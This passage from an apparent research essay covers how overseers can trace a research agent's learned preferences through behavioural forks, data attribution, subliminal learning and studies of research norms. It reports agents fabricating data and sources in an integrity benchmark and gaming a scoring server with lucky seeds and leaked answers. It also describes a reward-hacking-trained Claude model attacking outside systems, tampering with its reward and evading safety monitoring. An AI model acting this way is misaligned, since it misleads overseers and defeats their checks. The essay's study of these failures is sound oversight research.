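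|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, no run history in the prompt | 55% | 85% | +30 |
| Same, but the prompt states that the schedule will fit in memory | 52% | 83% | +31 |
| Same, but in the history schedules won 6 of 10 runs and filtering 1 of 10 | 8% | 40% | +32 |
| A large language model, no run history | 50% | 72% | +22 |
| Control: longer training (A) or a larger network (B) | 50% | 51% | +1 |

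With 200 answers per version, chance alone could produce a change of up to about ten points. The control shows no sign of a general shift in how the model answers, so the other changes probably reflect what it learned about schedules and filtering.

The second row tests whether the agent learned to avoid schedules because they tended to crash by running out of memory. If so, a guarantee that this one will fit should have brought the share choosing B back towards 52%. It stayed at 83%, so the agent seems averse to schedules themselves. In the third row, the agent often follows its learned preference despite contrary evidence in the prompt, which should worry an overseer more than the preference itself. The fourth row shows that the preference extends to a kind of model that was not part of any of the 40 runs.

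None of this required the training data or an explanation from the model. The overseer infers the reason from the differences between forks, so they have to think of a possible reason first and then write a fork that would reveal it.

Developers already compare training stages in this way for other traits. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a Gemini model that had only been pretrained on a large body of text and gave it supervised fine-tuning. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from these two stages, rather than from later ones such as reinforcement learning. It had expected otherwise, and warns that the result may not hold for other models. An overseer could be similarly surprised to find that a preference they attributed to a research agent's experiments was there before it ran any.

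Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, whereas comparing two checkpoints shows only that the trait became more common.

Researchers also use behavioural tests to check the other methods. Plunkett and colleagues could tell that models' reports were half right only because they had estimated the true weights from thousands of choices. Yoshida and colleagues graded their adapters against the answers that each model and its original version gave to 1,523 harmful requests.

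This method meets the faithfulness condition best, because it measures choices directly. A table of percentages is readable, and 2,000 short answers take far less compute than a single training run, though forks with long run histories take more. The method is weakest on completeness, because 30 methods make 435 possible pairs, and ten tasks would make that 4,350, before any variation in the history or the budget. The forks also lose their value if they end up in the training data. A model may also choose differently when a prompt looks like a test, and Bozoukov and colleagues warn that models able to describe their own behaviour may be better at hiding what they can do.

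The less reliable methods can help overseers decide which forks to write. Both Plunkett and colleagues and Yoshida and colleagues see self-reports as a source of ideas for closer investigation. If an adapter reports that the agent avoids methods with many failed runs, overseers can write ten forks about failure rates. If the report is false, they will have wasted a few thousand answers. If "noisy" turns up in the token list, they can test whether the agent recommends filtering data that has no mislabelled images.

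## Tracing a learned preference back to the experiments behind it

Giving a model the same choices before and after training can show that it now prefers data filtering, but not which of the 40 runs produced the preference. Training data attribution methods estimate this. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines such a method as a function that scores each training example by its importance to a given model output. Here the output is the agent's choice at run 41, and the training examples are its own experiments. If the nine crashes were among the highest-scoring examples, an overseer would know what to correct without reading all 40 logs.

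### Retraining without the run

If a run caused a preference, the preference would be weaker without it. The direct test is to leave run z out, train again from the same starting weights, and put the same question to the new model:

effect(z) = share choosing filtering after training on all runs − share choosing it after training without z

This is leave-one-out retraining, the ideal that many attribution methods try to approximate. As Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, if the data contain near copies, deleting one of them probably changes nothing, even if the copies matter a great deal together. Suppose the model chooses filtering 85% of the time, but only 68% when retrained without any of the nine crashes. Leaving out a single crash might not change the figure, because the model can learn the same thing from the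 other eight. Each crash would then have a measured effect of zero, although the nine together account for 17 percentage points.

Removing runs in groups avoids this, but 40 runs can form about a trillion groups. One approach is to train models on many random subsets of the data and work out from the results how much each example contributes. Park and colleagues regard this as close to the best possible answer, but it can require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Most research has therefore looked for estimates that need only one model or a few.

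### Estimating the effect from gradients

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the output that training aims for. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. A cheap estimate of a run's effect follows in three steps:

1. The developer trains on run z. This moves the weights against the run's gradient g_z, and the learning rate η sets how far: θ_new = θ_old − η g_z.
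2. The overseer chooses a target loss L that is low when the model picks filtering at run 41, and computes its gradient g_target. For a small move, L changes by about g_target · (θ_new − θ_old). The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives L_old − L_new ≈ η (g_target · g_z).

A positive result means that training on run z made the model more likely to choose filtering, and a negative result means it made that choice less likely.

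TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, adds up these products over every training step that used the run. Few developers store the weights at every step, so the practical version uses a handful of saved checkpoints. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the changes in loss that the approximation predicted for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. Pruthi and colleagues also gave 10% of the images in another data set wrong labels and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top fifth of this ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with fewer than half for two rival methods.

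Influence functions start from the end of training instead. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from robust statistics to ask how the final model would change if one example counted slightly more or less:

influence(z) = g_target · H⁻¹ g_z

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move from their trained values in each direction. For a simple digit classifier, the estimates closely matched what happened when Koh and Liang removed images and retrained. But the derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point that training has reached, which is not true of large neural networks. Park and colleagues found that, on standard image and language tasks, influence functions were poor predictors of the effects of retraining.

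Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, approximates the network with a much simpler model that has a good leave-one-out formula. It compresses the gradients and combines results from a few trained models. To grade the scores, Park and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of the data and checked whether the sum of the scores in each subset predicted how the retrained models' outputs ranked. In their tests, TRAK could match the random-subset approach while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

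### When a large gradient looks like a relevant one

In a hypothetical model with only two weights, the target gradient is (1, 0), so only the first weight affects the choice between filtering and schedules. The table gives scores for three of the agent's experiments. The influence function uses a Hessian with 2 in each diagonal entry and 1 elsewhere.

| Experiment | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Influence function |
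|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 5 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Run 18 | (−0.2, 0.9) | −0.2 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Run 33 | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

Run 33's dot product with the target gradient is six times run 5's, but more of run 33's gradient is on the second weight, which doesn't affect the choice. The cosine removes the effect of size by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. Run 33's gradient has length 5, so its cosine is 3/5. Run 5's gradient points almost exactly in the target direction, so run 5 ranks first by cosine. The influence function ranks run 33 first, but only by a factor of about two, because this Hessian links the two weights.

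Large gradients often come from examples to which the model gives very low probability, such as a run with bizarre code. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn overestimates the influence of such outliers. The dot product still captures a real effect under the plain training rule above, where run 33 would move the first weight furthest. But many developers use other rules, such as AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) adapts the estimate to AdamW to correct what it identifies as the dominant source of error, but tests it only on classification and language modelling, not on reinforcement learning.

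To find out what moved the preference, an overseer needs a dot product that matches the real training rule. Cosine similarity is better for finding the runs that were mainly about filtering. Ranking runs by gradient length alone is a useful baseline for both methods, because a method that does no better has found nothing specific to the preference.

### Data that depend on earlier training

These estimates assume a fixed set of training examples, but a research agent that trains as it works generates its own examples. If early crashes push it away from schedules, it runs fewer schedule experiments, and its next round of training consists mostly of filtering runs. Part of a crash's effect on what the agent learns therefore comes from changing which experiments it runs later.

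Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, describe this circular dependency in reinforcement learning and warn that ignoring it could produce errors that grow exponentially over training rounds. They therefore score the data only within a single round. These scores can still be informative. In a simple navigation game, the records that harmed learning most were often ones where the training algorithm had misjudged an action, for example by treating a poor move as a good one. For a research agent, a similar list might show that the reward had penalized schedules for crashes caused by batch size.

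Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the idea across rounds. Ideally, they would measure a record's influence by removing one use of it and replaying all later training, including the new data that the altered agent would have collected. In a simulated moon landing, two records looked harmful in the short term but helped the agent in the long run. Liu and colleagues checked their estimates on two simulated robots by removing subsets of data and retraining over two rounds. Their scores had rank correlations of about 0.19 and 0.22 with the real effects, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn and 1 for a perfect method.

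Accounting for changes in the later data added almost nothing in these tests. Liu and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere, and research seems a likely exception. A research agent that gives up on schedules may produce no more evidence about them, whereas a robot that learns one bad move still visits much the same states.

Developers already use such scores to choose training data. Liu and colleagues' filter reduced the number of attempts the agents needed by an average of 42.8%. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) drop a language model's attempts at reasoning problems when their gradients point away from the gradients of solutions that people preferred, and the models usually become more accurate. But a filter can work well by removing attempts that are worse on average, without identifying which attempts led to a particular habit.

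### A planted habit and the attempts that taught it

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution can find the causes of a habit in a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Nautiyal used a test harness called BehaviorTrace to plant a habit with a known cause, training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten worked examples introduced the link, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning followed. During the first 200 steps, a hidden bonus rewarded about half of the attempts that contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should identify the attempts that received the bonus.

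Nautiyal first checked that these attempts caused the habit, using an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus applied throughout training. The test measured the share of 20 prompts on which the model produced the word. Retraining without the rewarded attempts cut this share by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three repetitions with different seeds (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Removing the same number of randomly chosen attempts did not change the share. In one repetition, the model still produced the word in about 65% of tests after retraining without the rewarded attempts, because the ten worked examples had already taught much of the habit.

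The table compares this with what the gradient methods found in the main experiment.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the habit without the rewarded attempts (earlier setup) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Fall without equally many random attempts (earlier setup) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Training steps: precision of the cosine score | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Training steps: precision of gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
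| Training steps: precision expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Single attempts: direction of the gradient (chance is 0.5) | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Single attempts: size of the gradient (chance is 0.5) | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Single tokens: cosine with the target | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |

Each method selects as many of its top-ranked attempts as were truly responsible, and precision is the share of those selected that were responsible. The cosine score and versions of TracIn and TRAK all did four to five times better than chance. But ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the habit, did about as well and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds.

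This is because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. A group whose attempts all get the same reward contributes nothing. The hidden bonus created differences, so large gradients marked the steps where it was active. Every attempt within a step also shared one gradient, so the gradients could not distinguish the rewarded attempts from the rest. When Nautiyal looked only at the early steps that had changed the model, every method, including random ranking, scored within about 0.03 of chance.

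Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each attempt, using fresh responses from a saved checkpoint. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a response with the habit above one without it. At first the gradients seemed to work, but so did measuring the probability the model assigned to each response. By that checkpoint, 82–93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so responses without it were unusual for the model in general.

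After a correction for this, the direction of the gradient worked on seeds 1 and 2, and its size worked on seeds 0 and 2. With a new batch of responses from the seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is compatible with chance. Someone who ran the study once could have reached either conclusion.

The signal that held on all three seeds came from the gradient of the nonsense word itself. This gradient pointed towards the target when Nautiyal built the target from places where the word occurred in real responses. When Nautiyal instead built it by artificially placing the word at the start of a reply, the cosines were near zero or negative. The few tokens that carry the habit have little weight in the gradient of a whole response.

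A research agent also states a choice in few words within a long run, so scoring only those tokens may work better than scoring whole runs. But the habit Nautiyal studied is an easy case. It is one odd word, which a text search could find, in one small model, and nobody knows whether the token-level signal would still appear for a habit spread across a response. The removal test gave the clearest result, but Nautiyal already knew which attempts to remove.

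### Traits spread over a whole data set

Some traits can't be traced to a short list of training examples. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when a user objects. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during a training stage that taught the model to favour one response in each of about 260,000 pairs.

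Only 11 of those pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in none of them did the model give in to a false claim. In about half of the data, the preferred responses came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model. The large model was 22.5 times more likely to give in to users. When Blank and colleagues trained on this half of the data with the preferences reversed, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%.

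An established attribution method could not isolate the cause. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but here removing 60,000 had little effect. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full rise. The cause was a property of how developers had made the data, and almost any large sample had that property.

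A preference for filtering could arise in the same way. If every crash lowers the reward and schedules crash more often, thousands of runs will each slightly discourage schedules, and no single run will look unusual. Ranking the runs would help little, but reading the reward rule might be enough to explain the preference. An overseer should therefore ask for a record of how the training data was produced, including the reward rules, the time limits and the model that wrote each run.

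OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes such a case in deployed models, which had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality that accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered out training data with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. This habit was fairly easy to trace because OpenAI could count a rare word, but a preference for one research method over another has no such marker.

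Even when a group of examples is responsible, their individual scores may not predict the effect of removing them together. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) explains that removing a large group can change the weights a lot, while the usual estimates hold only for small changes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt to make a small language model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Penalising small clusters of tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

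### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

An overseer who has found the right data may still not understand what a model learned from it. In the clearest case, subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers the teacher generated. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers before training, so the lists never named the animal.

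The effect appears most reliably when teacher and student start as the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that it can also pass between different models if the teacher's prompts cover a broad enough range of subjects. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that the signal lies mainly in rare positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Ignoring those positions in training mostly removes the effect.

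The meaning of the training text seems to make little difference to whether a student model picks up its teacher's preference. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model that liked dolphins. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. A reviewer who read the contradictory text would have predicted the opposite preference.

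Students can also pick up a topic without the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues found that students named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers when their teacher loved cats and in 39% when it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. For the colour crimson, the teacher's attitude made a large difference. If research preferences behave in the same way, an agent trained on text by a model that avoids schedules could come to favour schedules more. These studies mostly concern preferences about things like animals and colours, so this possibility needs testing.

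In principle, attribution suits this problem well because it ignores what the text means. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three gradient methods on three models, with three target animals per model. The best method, an approximation of influence functions, worked well for dogs in one model, where training on only the top-scoring 10% of tokens produced the full effect. It separated the data much less clearly for elephants in the same model. On another model, scores for whole examples were close to useless except for dogs. They found no consistent explanation for the differences, so an overseer could not know beforehand whether the method would work for a given preference. As in Nautiyal's experiment, token scores were generally more useful than scores for whole examples.

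Other tools look more promising. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tested, and presents a method that can identify the hidden trait and prevent its transfer without harming task performance. Amjith and colleagues could name the trait of nearly every student from the change in its weights. Such tools show what a student learned, which may matter more to an overseer than where it came from. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* points out that even someone who correctly traced a behaviour to subliminal data would not see how the two are related. Knowing that a preference for filtering came from 300 specific runs would explain very little if those runs were about something else.

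### Thousands of runs and one written lesson

Suppose an agent trains on 3,000 of its own experiments and goes from choosing filtering 55% of the time to 85%. If every run contributed equally, each would account for 0.01 percentage points of the increase. Nautiyal's three models were trained with identical settings but showed the planted habit in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests. With that much random variation, nobody could measure a single run's effect by retraining without it. Any estimate of that effect would be weak evidence because nobody could check it.

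Overseers can still test specific explanations. If they suspect that crashed runs led to the preference, for example, they can ask the developer to retrain without those runs or with a corrected reward. If each retraining takes two hours on one GPU, as the distillation of Pan and colleagues' small adapter did, comparing two versions with five seeds each takes 20 GPU-hours. That is practical for a few important preferences, but not for each of the many choices an agent makes. Retraining also tests only the effect of the recorded runs. An agent that had never learned to avoid schedules would have run different experiments, and overseers would have to repeat the project to find out what it would have learned from them. For a project like Safdar and Saadeldin's, that would take another 2,400 GPU-hours.

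An overseer can delete a written lesson and ask the agent to choose again within minutes. If the system linked the lesson to its source runs, nobody has to estimate where it came from. But once a model has trained on a run, deleting that run from the archive doesn't change the model.

Unlike a lesson, though, accurate attribution could show what shaped a choice without relying on the agent's own account. At present, attribution is most useful for suggesting which runs to examine. An overseer could open the top-ranked runs, guess what they have in common and test that guess by retraining without the whole group. Rankings that change from seed to seed, or that match a ranking by gradient size, are not worth following up.

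## Whether self-generated experience escapes human curation and research norms

Even if an overseer finds the runs behind a preference, that doesn't settle whether the agent should have learned from them. For much of the human text that models train on, people had already asked a version of this question, because reviewers, editors and developers filtered it. Nobody may do the same for an agent's own experiments, which leads to a worry about agents that train on them:

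1. People selected much of the text that models learn from. They favoured work that followed research norms, which are standards of scientific conduct such as running controls, reporting failures and not gaming the measure.
2. Models take on these norms when they train on the text.
3. An agent's own results go through no such selection.
4. Training on those results rewards whatever scores well, so the norms wear away without anyone noticing.

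If this is right, an agent's judgment becomes both less readable and less trustworthy as it learns more from its own experience. The evidence supports some steps in this argument much better than others.

### What journal decisions put into the weights

Human selection can shape a model's weights through simple labels. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on articles from journals in eight fields. They cut each article down to its research question and theoretical framing, removing the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts sorted the journals into four tiers of prestige. From the shortened texts, the models learned to output only the tier of the journal that had accepted each article.

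Each field supplied between about 2,100 and 5,600 training examples, and the test articles all appeared after June 2025. The best model in each field was right between 55.0% of the time (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). The main set of 24 models cost about $80 in fees and 72 GPU-hours to train. For management research, Gong and colleagues also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 11 frontier models:

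| Judge | Management articles placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Model trained to reason before answering | 40.3% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained directly on journal decisions | 59.2% |

The majority vote leaves out 31 of the 120 articles, on which the editors tied. The test scores answers against the journal's tier, not the quality of the idea. The trained models had seen thousands of such answers, while each editor rated eight articles without any practice, so the models' lead shows that they had learned where articles end up. *Merit or networks?* (2026), which uses a similar model to study publishing, also warns that the model's score does not measure intrinsic merit, and that using the score to explain where papers appear is partly circular.

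The models gave no reasons for their labels, and there may have been no agreed reasons for them to learn. The editors agreed on the exact tier barely more often than chance. Gong and colleagues argue that journals collectively apply standards that no single reviewer can put into words, a field-wide form of what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. The model that had to reason before answering did worse than the models that learned the label directly, which fits this view. But it was also trained with reinforcement learning, which gives a model less information per example than the right answer does, so the gap may not come from the reasoning.

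A model trained on journal decisions is therefore about as hard to question as a model trained on the 40 runs, even though human curation can improve its judgment. It gives a verdict and a level of confidence. The confidence is useful, because the most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average, but it doesn't tell an overseer why an idea looked promising.

Gong and colleagues warn that models trained this way may also inherit the curation's biases towards incremental work and dominant paradigms. The standards they learn go out of date too. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 was right 46.7% of the time on the new articles, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent ones. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many in the top tier, probably because competition for space in top journals has grown.

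The largest distortion may be omission, since researchers typically publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that failed. A paper based on the 40-run example would probably report the five gains from data filtering and perhaps mention that learning-rate schedules helped less. It would be unlikely to list the 16 schedules that failed or the nine that crashed. An agent can learn more about such failures from its own log, which records them.

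### The norms that models inherit, and the ones they don't

The table understates what the frontier models learned from ordinary training, which included a great deal of published research. Their scores there were little better than guessing, but when Gong and colleagues showed three of them pairs of management articles from different tiers, they picked the one from the more prestigious journal in 74% to 79% of cases. A model trained on journal decisions did so in 84.3%. So the frontier models had learned much of the order of the tiers and had trouble mainly with the boundaries between them. Six of the 11 never put any article in the lowest tier.

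Norms of conduct are separate from a sense of quality. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models from early 2026 on research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, such as analysing a data file with column headings but no data. The right response was to stop and say so. People judged each run from the report and the record of the agent's actions. In 15.6% of 231 runs the agent committed clear misconduct, and in another 18.6% its work was unsound in some other way.

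The results varied greatly with the type of temptation. Each row below covers 21 runs.

| What the task tempted the agent to do | Clear misconduct | Misconduct or unsound work |
|---|---|---|
| Use the test data while tuning a method | 0% | 0% |
| Report only the favourable measures | 0% | 0% |
| Treat a correlation as a cause | 19.0% | 52.3% |
| Invent steps missing from a procedure | 23.8% | 61.9% |
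| Fill in missing data | 33.3% | 80.9% |
| Break a stated rule about tools or methods | 33.3% | 95.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the explicit rules of data science but not when to stop. This may be partly because of what gets published. Textbooks tell readers not to tune a method on test data, but researchers rarely publish a study they abandoned because the data file was empty, so models have few examples of stopping to learn from.

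Given an empty file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, then named machines that did not exist and gave them a maintenance schedule. When a chemistry notebook marked some steps as not fully written down, the model Kimi filled in exact settings and attributed them to a comparison with the literature, so an overseer who read only the finished procedure would have seen a source for every number.

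Whether agents disclose fabrication depends partly on their instructions. When Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pressed agents to finish the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents made up data just as often, but they almost always admitted it. That is a large improvement for an overseer, who can discard invented data if the report mentions it. The test has only three tasks of each kind, and each model tried each task once, so the rates for single categories are rough.

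Agents' reports were often unreliable in other tests too. *Beyond fabrication* cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its developers inspected. It also cites a study in which research agents defended explanations that their own data contradicted.

None of these agents had trained on a library of its own research, so their weak norms didn't come from self-generated research experience. But frontier models also go through reinforcement learning on many other tasks before release. Yang and colleagues suspect that this training rewards models for producing an answer and never for withholding one. Their test can't show whether the models never learned the norms from human text or lost them in later training.

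### Where people still select

Nobody reviews most of an agent's individual results, but people make many of the choices that determine which results it gets and what it learns from them:

| What shapes the agent's experience | Who usually decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The problem and the score | People | The ten unwanted behaviours in Anthropic's August study |
| The starting direction | People or the agent | A suggestion to try interpretability tools |
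| The training tasks | Developers | Removing tasks that reward misconduct |
| The reward | Developers, through a rule | A penalty of −1.0 for a run that the agent's own error stopped |
| Which runs to remember or train on | A rule or model that developers chose | A filter that kept 2,397 of 15,792 runs |
| The next experiment | The agent | Data filtering for run 41 |
| What a result means | The agent | "Learning-rate schedules rarely help" |

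In most of these rows, people choose a rule and never see the items it selects. A journal reviewer reads the paper, but a filter sorts thousands of runs that nobody has read. Selection by rule is easier to inspect in one way, because a crash penalty is a single line that an overseer can read, question and change, whereas the editors in management could not agree on their standards. But a mistake in the rule affects every run it is applied to. A reviewer who read about the nine crashes would probably see that they were no evidence against schedules, but the penalty would always count them against schedules.

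People also have to keep repairing the rules. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic reported that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misaligned behaviour. It also said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. Human selection was in place in this case but still missed an important problem.

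People can even put their taste into the reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citation counts to predict which research ideas would have more impact. A second model then trained on the first one's scores and learned to propose ideas that scored well. The second model learns from its own proposals, but the research community's past choices determine which of them count as good, so self-generated experience with this kind of reward has not escaped human curation. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and partly reflect a journal's prestige and an author's connections.

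### Nine agents with different starting points

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an April 2026 Anthropic experiment in which people set up the problem and agents did the rest. The problem was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The experiment used two small models, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. Agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for people, the best result from four published methods that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning.

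Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace and could submit predictions to a separate scoring server as often as it liked. The agents shared findings and code. People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, and the agents chose everything after that. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent was to use interpretability tools, for example, and another was to consider giving some training data more weight.

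The starting points mattered a great deal. Wen and colleagues ran another nine agents without them and had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families, such as data filtering or self-training (in which a model learns from its own answers). They tracked the variety of ideas with the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of agents working on family k at a given time. Nine agents spread over nine families would score about 3.2 bits, and nine agents in one family would score 0. Without assigned directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had.

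This crowding counts against the idea that experience frees an agent from human influence. The agents had a precise score and could try anything, yet they settled on well-known kinds of method, much as 98% of the methods against sycophancy in the August study followed one well-known paper. The agents could also see on the forum which of the other agents' ideas had scored well, which may explain some of the convergence. A sentence or two from a person added variety that the agents did not produce by themselves.

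More detailed human guidance made results worse. In development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that did not. A pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked badly, because many sounded principled but failed. This may help explain why human ideas did not improve results in the August study, where agents had to begin by implementing one specific idea. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to give up some kinds of human control and keep others.

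The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They found accidental patterns in the data that gave away answers, tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and worked out some of the hidden answers from the scoring server's responses. When the researchers closed one gap, the agents found others. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and concluded that people need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated research.

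The 97% is probably somewhat too high, since the agents could submit as often as they liked. Tests on new tasks are a better check. The top method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about twice the human baseline. The second method the researchers tested recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they used the idea poorly, but also note that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

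The logs of such projects record every dead end, including those that journals leave out, and Wen and colleagues suggest using them to train future agents. Those agents would also learn the tricks with random seeds and hidden answers unless these were removed from the logs first. In the August study, monitors confirmed cheating in 2.4% of methods, and a filter would have to catch such cases among thousands of runs.

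### Reporting, method and choice of problem

Training on scores affects at least three kinds of research norms in different ways: norms of honest reporting, such as disclosing that data are invented; norms of method, such as running controls; and norms about which problems deserve attention. The claim that such training erodes research norms is too general to capture these differences.

Honest reporting is the research norm most at risk, because most scores don't depend on the report. If a program grades an agent's predictions, a truthful account of how the agent made them doesn't raise its score. When telling the truth would lower the score, training can penalize honesty.

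The clearest evidence of damage to a model's wider conduct comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic researchers trained a large Claude model by reinforcement learning on 80 of the company's own training environments, all of which they knew to be open to reward hacking. The model learned to cheat on these tasks and also behaved far worse elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, even though it had described those systems as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in these tests. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring.

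The model seemed well behaved when there was no sign of a grader. Qi and colleagues found no signs of self-preservation or of sabotaging research, and they warn that ordinary alignment tests would hardly have revealed a problem. A research agent could therefore give an overseer excellent answers about good practice and still break the rules when competing for a leaderboard score. To find out, the overseer would have to test the agent on a scored task where it could cheat. Reading its reasoning would also help, since the model wrote openly about wanting to satisfy the grader. A developer who penalised such reasoning might lose that clue, as Google's accidental training run suggests.

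The experiment supports a narrower claim than the original argument makes. Qi and colleagues picked environments where cheating was rewarded, to imitate a developer who had made no serious effort to prevent it, so the experiment doesn't show that a sound score has the same effect. The environments also didn't involve an agent choosing its own experiments, so it is unknown how far the result carries over to research judgment.

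Agents are more likely to follow methodological norms when doing so raises their scores. The agents in the April experiment usually ran extensive ablation studies, removing parts of a method to see which mattered, and this eliminated most of the useless parts. Agents without a fixed workflow also tested ideas using little compute before committing to a full training run. Nobody had to enforce either habit, because both help an agent raise its score. Reporting all the random seeds lowers the reported score, because the luckiest seed always looks better than the average.

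So the norms most at risk are those that protect other people from misleading results but put the researcher at a disadvantage. Developers can reward agents for following some of these norms. If the final score comes from new data the agent could never query, picking lucky seeds no longer helps, and the agent has a reason to find methods that hold up. Yang and colleagues' test suggests another change, rewarding agents that stop and explain why a task can't be done.

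Wen and colleagues give another example of a useful norm that depends on more than the score. When an idea fails because training became unstable, a program that keeps and drops ideas purely by their scores might abandon the whole direction, whereas a language model can read the training logs, find the fault, correct the settings and try again. In the 40-run example, the program might count the nine crashes against the schedules, while the language model could rerun them with smaller batches. The habit of asking why something failed probably came from human text, and training on the final score alone would reward it only when the second attempt worked.

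Scores are least informative about which problems are worth solving. When people choose the problem in advance, rewards depend only on how the agent solves it, so the agent learns nothing about whether the problem was worth the effort. The agent's choices within the problem can still narrow. The agents without assigned directions converged on a few families of approaches, and the agents that Zhong and colleagues trained raised fewer new questions from one round to the next.

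Wen and colleagues question how much taste matters here. If agents can run enough small, quick experiments, trying varied ideas may substitute for judgment, and a plain idea may work better than an elegant one. That is plausible for problems with a quick and reliable score, but variety helps little when an experiment takes a month or when nobody agrees on what success would look like.

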